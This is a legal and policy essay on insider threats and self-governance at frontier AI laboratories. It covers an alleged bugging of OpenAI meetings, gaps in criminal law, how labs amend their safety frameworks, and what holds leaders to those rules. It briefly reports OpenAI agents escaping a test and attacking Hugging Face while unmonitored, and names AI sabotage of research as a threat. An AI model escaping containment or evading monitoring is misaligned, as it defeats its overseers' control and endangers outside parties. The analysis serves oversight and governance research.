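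Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On or about 28 September 2026 he hid the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in the executives' conference room, where they often discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with the government. He had no authority to use the room. OpenAI staff found the device two days later. It was a board with a microphone that sold for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*.

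OpenAI did much of the investigation itself, including tracing the device and filming Alfozan when he came back to check on it. Security staff kept the second recorder they had found in his unattended bag. After he collected the bag, Alfozan sent the company a list of "stolen" items that included cash, sunglasses and a power bank but no recorder, according to Gioino (2026) in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. OpenAI also reported him to the FBI.

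The company could not find out what he had recorded, because it recovered no readable files from the device's memory card. It had no power to search his phone or home, or to stop him from leaving the country. He held a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and his wife and baby flew out the next day on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. His lawyers said he had a US citizenship interview in November and did not intend to flee.

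Investigators then found the recordings that OpenAI had been unable to find. A prosecutor told the court that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 audio files, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI. He had put some in a Dropbox account and used AI to make transcripts, which he sorted by date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Investigators also found photographs on his phone of a partnership document marked "confidential".

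Prosecutors have so far charged him only with illegal interception, which carries up to five years. The charge fit what they knew in October. The Wiretap Act has a clause specifically for bugs on business premises, and it covers anyone who "endeavors" to intercept a conversation, so they did not have to prove that the device had captured any conversation. They also did not have to identify a trade secret, show that he meant to harm OpenAI or name a foreign government as the beneficiary. Less than two months earlier, Chhabria had thrown out Ding's espionage counts for lack of proof that a foreign government was the beneficiary.

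Officials have described the case in much graver terms. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the arrest to national security, and in October prosecutors wrote that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. But in November they told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later the prosecutor said that investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because having such material does not prove that he stole it.

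In October, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. On 24 November he granted bail on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. More serious charges remain possible.

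### When leadership gives permission

Trade-secret theft and economic espionage require someone to take a secret without authorisation, and the law on computer access has a similar condition. A laboratory owns its model weights, and its leadership normally speaks for it. If the chief executive ordered an engineer to copy the weights to a private server, the copying would therefore usually not be an offence under these laws, however dangerous it was to everyone else.

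A chief executive is not the company, so one who copied the weights for himself behind the board's back would be stealing them like anyone else. The company's permission also has to come before the act. In 2016 Joe Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, arranged a $100,000 payment to hackers who had taken customer data, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken none. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. He argued on appeal that Uber's agreement with the hackers had retroactively authorised their access, so there was no felony to conceal. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected the argument in March 2025.

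Another weakness is that these laws mostly punish taking information. The criminal statute on trade secrets lists copying, downloading, altering, destroying and sending a secret, among other acts, but does not list using it. Suppose an engineer who is allowed to query an unreleased model has it plan a break-in at an electricity company, then does nothing with the plan. He has accessed nothing he wasn't allowed to and copied none of his employer's secrets. The laboratory can dismiss him, but prosecutors would have a hard time finding a federal crime to charge him with.

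The laws on nuclear weapons work differently. The Atomic Energy Act's ban on passing on restricted data applies to anyone who has it "lawfully or unlawfully", so a valid login is no defence. The head of a weapons laboratory cannot authorise publication either. Congress gave that decision to the Energy Department, which must make it jointly with the Pentagon if the data mainly concern military use. If the two disagree, the President decides. The military's two-person rule can also be breached without anything going missing.

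### Fraud, conspiracy and other general crimes

Federal prosecutors can also use broader laws such as wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison and covers any scheme to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a company's confidential information is property, so an engineer who lied to the colleague whose approval he needed and then copied the weights would probably be guilty of fraud as well as theft. Because computing time costs money, prosecutors could also argue that booking expensive chips under a false project name is obtaining property by deception.

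The Supreme Court has kept fraud law from going much further. *Kelly v. United States* (2020) concerned New Jersey officials who closed lanes to a busy bridge to punish a mayor and lied about the reason. The Court overturned their convictions because they had not set out to obtain money or property, and the cost of the workers' time was incidental. An engineer who lied to plant a hidden loyalty, and wanted nothing of value for himself, would rely on the same reasoning. Fraud also requires a deceived victim, and leaders who approve a scheme have not been deceived. Executives can commit securities fraud by lying to shareholders about security, but that offense covers only the lie.

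Laws on bribery and foreign agents have more promise against ordinary insiders. An employee who takes a bribe to betray his employer can be guilty of a form of wire fraud even if the employer loses no property. Under 18 U.S.C. 951, anyone who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the Attorney General faces up to ten years in prison. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, under that statute for helping Saudi officials who wanted to identify their critics on the platform. His colleague Ali Alzabarah left the country before prosecutors could charge him, and prosecutors cited his departure when they opposed bail for Alfozan. Neither law requires proof that a secret left the company, but the fraud law requires a bribe from an outsider and Section 951 requires direction by a foreign government.

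Conspiracy law adds little. The general federal offence, which carries up to five years in prison, requires an agreement either to commit another federal crime or to defraud the United States. An agreement between two employees to get round a company rule is not enough, though leaders who agree to deceive a federal agency about their security may well have conspired to defraud the United States. California's version also covers agreements to do acts "injurious to the public health", but a conviction based on such a vague phrase would invite a constitutional challenge. New York makes it a crime to recklessly put others at serious risk of injury, but California has no general law of that kind.

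Permission from a company's leaders does not excuse harm that its model does to outsiders. A chief executive cannot consent on behalf of a hospital whose network his model attacks, and developing a biological weapon can bring life imprisonment no matter who owns the computers. People who conspire to overthrow the government by force face up to 20 years in prison for seditious conspiracy. The legal gap is in the preparation for such acts, the stage at which insider controls are supposed to work. No federal statute makes it a crime for a company's leaders to have a hidden loyalty trained into their own model, reserve its strongest capabilities for themselves or switch off the logs of what they asked it to do. California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its published framework, but the company pays them, not its leaders.

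Congress could make it a crime to break a laboratory's security rules. Ding's lawyers argued at his trial that Google and the government were already turning the company's employee rules into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). "That is not a crime." The jury convicted him, but the objection would be much stronger against a statute that did criminalize breaking company rules. Executives would in effect be writing criminal law for their staff, and could use it against an employee who took a harmless shortcut or spoke to a journalist. They could also avoid prosecution themselves by changing a rule before breaking it.

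## How laboratories have changed their own security rules

Anthropic's board must approve every change to the company's security framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, some looser and some stricter than the ones they replaced. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also write their own frameworks and decide how to amend them.

### Who can amend a framework

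Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not have to give earlier notice or invite comments.

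The Trust has more power over some decisions than over the rules. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes this requirement as an extra commitment for special cases. The board could delete the requirement after consulting the Trust, even if the Trust objected.

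Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides on changes to the framework. A Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, since the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and the full board can reverse them, but leadership does not need the board's approval first. The framework sets no deadline for publishing an amendment.

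OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. The company's legal department manages updates and presents material ones to a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the same deadline that California's SB 53 sets for large developers. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also send updates to the European AI Office within five business days.

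Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, according to a footnote in its policy. Either company can therefore amend its better-known framework without changing the text that California enforces. Anthropic's ten security controls have legal force in California only where its compliance document repeats them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, calls that document weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his criticism.

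The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework name internal councils that review the company's response when a model reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities, but the editions describe no vote for amending the framework.

### A footnote about insiders

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that the ASL-3 standard had to stop, and the change extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In a log on its website, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision". It put the standard into force eight days after the change.

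Anthropic gave two reasons. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's refusals, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft did not add much to the risk. For AI that automates research, it worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which generally does not require anyone to steal weights.

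The first argument is weaker than it looks because, even if there are few potential thieves, one engineer who posted the weights online would give everyone a copy whose safeguards they could remove. The nuclear rules, by contrast, put the heaviest checks on the few people with the most access. Anthropic could reply that such a leak is very unlikely, which may be true, but it gave no estimate. It said it could not yet stop these insiders, so it may have narrowed the standard partly to meet it in time.

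Both reasons also assume that the danger is theft or the AI itself, so neither covers an employee who misuses a model on the company's own machines or tampers with its training. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against such people, but only once AI can automate research, and the company does not promise to do so alone.

### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026 Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with narrower promises. Both main ones concern "highly capable" models, those that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up:

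- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.

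Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. It said it made the change because a developer that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In April, after questions from readers, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom that a company with no policy also has.

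Anthropic has since revised the definition of the threshold twice. Under the July 2026 text, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. This may be a sensible reading of a concept that the company admits is hard to define. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic must delay and when it must submit a heavily redacted risk report to outside reviewers, so changing the definition can postpone both duties even if their wording stays the same.

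In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promises to publish risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals, not hard commitments. One goal is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders". If Anthropic achieves this, it will watch its staff more closely than it does under the published ASL-3 controls. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the original wording of past goals. One, set in February with a deadline of January 2027, was to find ways past Anthropic's own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported finishing in October.

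The security measures in the risk reports are easier to drop. Anthropic promises either to follow them or to disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. It could therefore suspend the requirement for a second approval for access to model weights and tell the public months later, though it also says it should try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase the risk.

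Calvin objects that version 3 abandoned any commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including the delayed release of Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that they did. These examples are evidence about the current leaders' judgement, but an outsider who relies on a written rule wants protection in case that judgement changes.

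### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The April 2025 edition dropped the lower grades and allowed the release of models with "High" capabilities if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

It also included a clause for the case in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI gave as its reason that such a release could raise the risk to the world whatever it did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, and it accepts three further conditions:

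- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The publicity condition is the strongest, because OpenAI could not use the clause openly without attracting criticism. The others depend on OpenAI's own assessment, and the last sets a minimum that falls if the rival is careless enough. In the change log, OpenAI presented the clause as clarifying its focus on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what others have already released. Google DeepMind had similarly warned two months earlier that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

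The same edition was stricter in other ways. It required safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, before OpenAI could use a model with High cyber capabilities internally on a large scale. It also listed security practices for High models, including approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for reducing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks laboratories' safety practices, found the new text clearer and much better on misalignment. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked.

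### After the summer of 2026

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites that incident, and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was rewriting its safety framework and admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring, which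 checks a model's output piece by piece, mandatory for its most capable training runs. This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent more computing power.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned run, and had stopped many Astra-related research projects until they met a tougher security standard. These steps were at least close to the halt that the framework required. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which designated Astra the company's first Critical model on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 edition of the framework. OpenAI seems to have reached the threshold before publishing the update it had expected to make first.

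In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release, including sandboxes and close monitoring. These measures tighten security, and OpenAI accepted trade-offs to adopt them, but they are mainly meant to contain models and do much less about employees.

### The case for rules that can change

The laboratories argue that a young field needs rules it can revise, and their records partly support this. Anthropic's first policy required tests of a model's capabilities at least every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic said that the delay allowed better tests, and that it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one forced teams to rush. It also found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these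 lapses minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

Anthropic broke the rule, judged the breach harmless and then relaxed the rule. A regulator might have allowed the longer interval too, but nobody outside the company had the authority to refuse it. The need to keep rules up to date does not justify giving the final decision to the company that has to follow them. The Air Force also revises its missile safety rules as weapons and threats change, but an official outside the service has to approve the revisions.

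Flexible rules have also let Anthropic tighten its controls quickly. In April 2026 it gave the Trust power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose redactions. The same revision reduced the required audience for the full reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. This protects sensitive information from insiders, but it also leaves fewer employees able to notice if leadership describes the risks misleadingly.

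### How the state changes its rules

To change a regulation, a federal agency normally has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposal, invites public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes the final rule with its reasons, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, proposed a major revision of its security rules in October 2006 and finished it in March 2009.

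Opponents can then go to court. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the government's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the agency had not adequately explained the repeal. SB 53 requires a laboratory to publish a justification for a material change, but it gives no court or official the power to reject a bad one.

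Many of the rules that guard against insiders never go through this process. The act exempts military functions, so the Pentagon can change its two-person requirements without seeking public comment. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions, which helps explain how the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models by letter.

A president can replace an executive order even faster, by signing a new one. Presidents rewrote the rules on classified information in 1982, 1995, 2003 and 2009. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights. The same day, he granted interim Top Secret clearances for up to six months to White House staff whose background investigations were unfinished.

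Anthropic's chief executive formally has less freedom to change the company's policy than a president has to change the clearance rules, because he needs his board's approval. But a laboratory's board can replace its entire framework at one meeting, while a president cannot override a statute. The Atomic Energy Act's restrictions on weapons data and the criminal penalties for espionage stay in force until Congress repeals them, and a court can strike down an order that conflicts with them.

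## Devices that hold leaders to written rules

No official outside a laboratory has to approve changes to its security rules, so anyone who relies on those rules needs a binding device, an arrangement that makes it hard or impossible for leaders to change or ignore a rule. Laboratories have built some of these devices into their corporate structures, and legislators have created others. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. How well a device binds leaders depends on who can undo it and how fast, who learns of a change, and who can go to court.

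### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the company's security framework. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and it can also remove them. Its five trustees serve one-year terms. They choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to design the Trust.

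Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Under the company's prospectus, they also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Trustees who objected to a weakened rule would have to persuade the directors they had appointed to restore it, or replace those directors with people who would.

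The Trust's majority on the board is recent and has already lapsed once. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given Trust-appointed directors a majority. In May another of them, Jay Kreps, resigned, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors appointed by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the company's charter let the chief executive break a tie. For more than four months, the Trust's directors could not outvote him if the other two shareholder-elected directors sided with him.

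In 2023 Anthropic and its lawyers described three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* called this route a "failsafe" for an experimental structure and said the required supermajority would grow with the Trust's power, but gave no figures. An essay from before the stock-market listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. According to loops, Anthropic had still not published the Trust's governing agreement in early October 2026.

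The listing in November shifted much of the stockholders' power to the founders. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly control one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can decide how that share votes. If the failsafe counts votes in the same way, outside investors can no longer reach a supermajority against the founders, and the founders need allies to reach one themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees hold a separate class of share that votes on only a few matters.

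Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, are two of the seven founders. The people the Trust has to restrain therefore hold part of the power to undo it, although they would need other founders and probably the staff to agree.

The founders' power can expire. If fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

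Trustees have a right to advance notice of some major decisions. loops gives two examples from the charter, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Neither would cover a change to an internal security control. The trustees may also ask for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company can refuse if, for example, the information is confidential to customers.

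Morley and colleagues wrote that the company and long-standing groups of large stockholders can go to court to enforce the agreement. They mention no such right for employees or the public. If trustees neglected their duty to the public, only the company and those stockholders would clearly have the right to sue, and they might welcome the neglect.

### OpenAI's Foundation and two attorneys general

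OpenAI began as a charity, and in the United States state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The reorganisation took effect on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI had made several commitments:

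- The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, even one that the company's own thresholds would allow.
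- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee has a more useful power for insider controls than Anthropic's Trust does. It directly oversees the company's security practices, so it could order leadership to restore a dropped control within days, without replacing any directors. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

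The Foundation is less independent than its committee. At the time of the reorganisation, every member of its board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Disciplining the company's directors would therefore have required the same people to act against themselves. The charity's earlier board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

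OpenAI cannot cancel these commitments on its own without risking a lawsuit from either attorney general. Both officials answer to voters and neither works for OpenAI, which makes them the closest thing a laboratory has to the Pentagon official who signs off on the Air Force's missile rules. Their role is narrower, though, because the commitments cover who holds power over the company and do not list security controls. An attorney general would have no vote on whether engineers need a second approver. Neither appears to have taken OpenAI to court over the commitments so far.

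### Directors' duties in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter.

The directors' balancing duty is easy to satisfy. Courts will accept a balancing decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors owe no duty to members of the public as such, so a person who fears harm from a stolen model has no claim against them.

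Only stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over the balancing. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2 per cent would have cost about $22 billion. Since 19 November 2026, an investor with roughly 24,000 shares has been able to sue.

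Most investors who sue will probably want more profit, and the duty does more to protect leaders from those suits than to force them to be careful. Anthropic warned buyers that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit. A chief executive could cite that warning and Delaware law to defend keeping a slow security control, but could also defend dropping it by saying he had weighed the same interests and reached the opposite decision.

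### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules let regulators penalize a company for breaking its published rules. Neither the Trust nor the Foundation provides such a penalty.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the main duties cover | Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have revenue above $500 million | Largely the same | Providers of models that exceed 10²⁵ operations, a level at which the Act presumes systemic risk |
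| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Material change to the framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Largely the same | Send it to the European AI Office within five business days |
| Serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
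| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |

Illinois's SB 315 relies on the same kind of framework duty.

SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The company must review the framework at least once a year. It must send California's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues note that both state laws leave developers wide discretion over what those reports contain.

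Incident-reporting rules do little about theft by insiders. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a departing engineer took a full copy of a laboratory's weights, the laboratory might therefore have nothing to report under that heading until someone was killed or injured as a result.

A company that writes its own rules can usually find a reading under which it complied. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cyber capability, and the company's framework called for safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also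 act autonomously over long periods. California's Attorney General does not appear to have penalised a laboratory under the law yet.

A lab's leaders cannot repeal a statute, although they can lobby. State legislatures can repeal their own laws, and Congress could override all the state laws at once. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

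The European Commission has the strongest sanctions. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and, through the Commission, require safeguards or restrict the model's sale. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on revenue reported by The Tech Portal. A Commission fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers only since August, and does not appear to have used it.

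A company that signed the code of practice can leave it, but would then have to show another way that its cybersecurity is adequate. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office, and a laboratory can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. In California and New York, only the Attorney General can sue a laboratory for breaking its framework, so customers and other members of the public have to persuade that office to act.

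### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them. One of its cases concerned an insider control at Uber. In 2014, after reports that staff had been looking up passengers' journeys, the company said it closely monitored employees' access to customer data. According to the FTC's 2017 complaint, Uber built an automated system to do this but stopped using it less than a year later. Uber settled without paying a fine, but agreed to keep a privacy programme and have outside assessors audit it every two years for 20 years.

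The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, and penalties follow if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. An order also puts a company under FTC oversight for two decades, which constrains it much more tightly than its own framework does.

Deception law covers blog posts, risk reports and interviews as well as official frameworks. But it applies only if the promise is definite enough to be false and important to the people who heard it. A business customer might well care whether one employee can copy the weights of the model it uses, though a casual chatbot user probably would not.

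California's prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each deceptive act under the state's unfair competition law. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. No British statute requires a laboratory to publish or follow a security framework, but the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

Stockholders of a listed company can also sue if false statements inflated the share price. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a similar case against SolarWinds, a software firm that Russian hackers had breached. The firm had said on its website that it tightly limited staff access. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the commission's case but let the fraud claim over that web page proceed. The commission abandoned the suit in November 2025, so no court decided whether the claim was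 valid.

On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise was broader than anything in Anthropic's framework, which makes delay depend largely on what competitors do, a condition the speech did not set. But a court would struggle to hold him to it, since "confidence" is a state of mind and judges tend to treat broad assurances as corporate optimism. The statement in Anthropic's Risk Report about a second employee approving each request would be far easier to prove false.

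Some outsiders have gone to court without relying on a written promise. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Such a case depends on the danger of the models, so a company could lose it even if it followed all its own rules.

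### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urged the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. It proposed, among other measures, that specialists from outside organisations work inside laboratories as embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

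Little is publicly known about what either company has done since. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus in late October and understood it to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

The promise's usefulness depends on its terms. An evaluator who can test models but cannot see access logs would learn nothing about insiders. One who sees the logs but has signed a strict confidentiality agreement could warn only the people responsible for the problem. Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants work for a government regulator that can shut the plant, whereas a company can withdraw the access of an evaluator it invited. If it did, the evaluator might have a claim for breach of contract, but the public would not.

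Evaluators inside the building might hear of a change the same day, while a regulator that depends on reports can learn of it a month late. A company that had publicly welcomed evaluators would also find it embarrassing to send them away, particularly if they were free to explain why they had left.

### Removing the second approver in a week

In an invented case, Anthropic's leadership decides on a Monday that staff should no longer need a colleague's approval to access model weights. The wait is holding up a training run, and a rival is about to release a new model. The change takes effect on Friday.

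Anthropic has published this rule, and it is specific enough that an employee or inspector could check compliance by comparing access records with approval records. But it appears in an appendix to the Risk Report, not in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy does not require a board vote to drop it.

| Device | Effect by Friday | When somebody outside leadership would learn |
|---|---|---|
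| Board vote on the framework | None, because the framework's text does not change | When management tells the directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, though it could later replace directors | No known notice right applies, but trustees can ask |
| Duty to balance interests | None, though a stockholder could sue later | When the change becomes public |
| SB 53 | A violation if the document that California enforces still promises a second approver | Up to 30 days after the company amends that document |
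| EU code of practice | A possible breach on the same condition | The AI Office, within five business days of an amendment |
| Deception law | A possible case if the old description stays up | When a journalist, customer or regulator finds out |
| Embedded evaluators | None beyond an objection | Perhaps the same day, if they can see access records |

California's SB 53 has the best chance of catching a decision by Anthropic to drop the second approver, but competent lawyers could still avoid a clear violation. If the company's SB 53 compliance document commits it only to strict access controls, it can drop the second approver and cite its bandwidth limits and monitoring. If the document requires a second approver, the company can amend it, drop the control a few days later, and publish the new text with its justification a few weeks after that.

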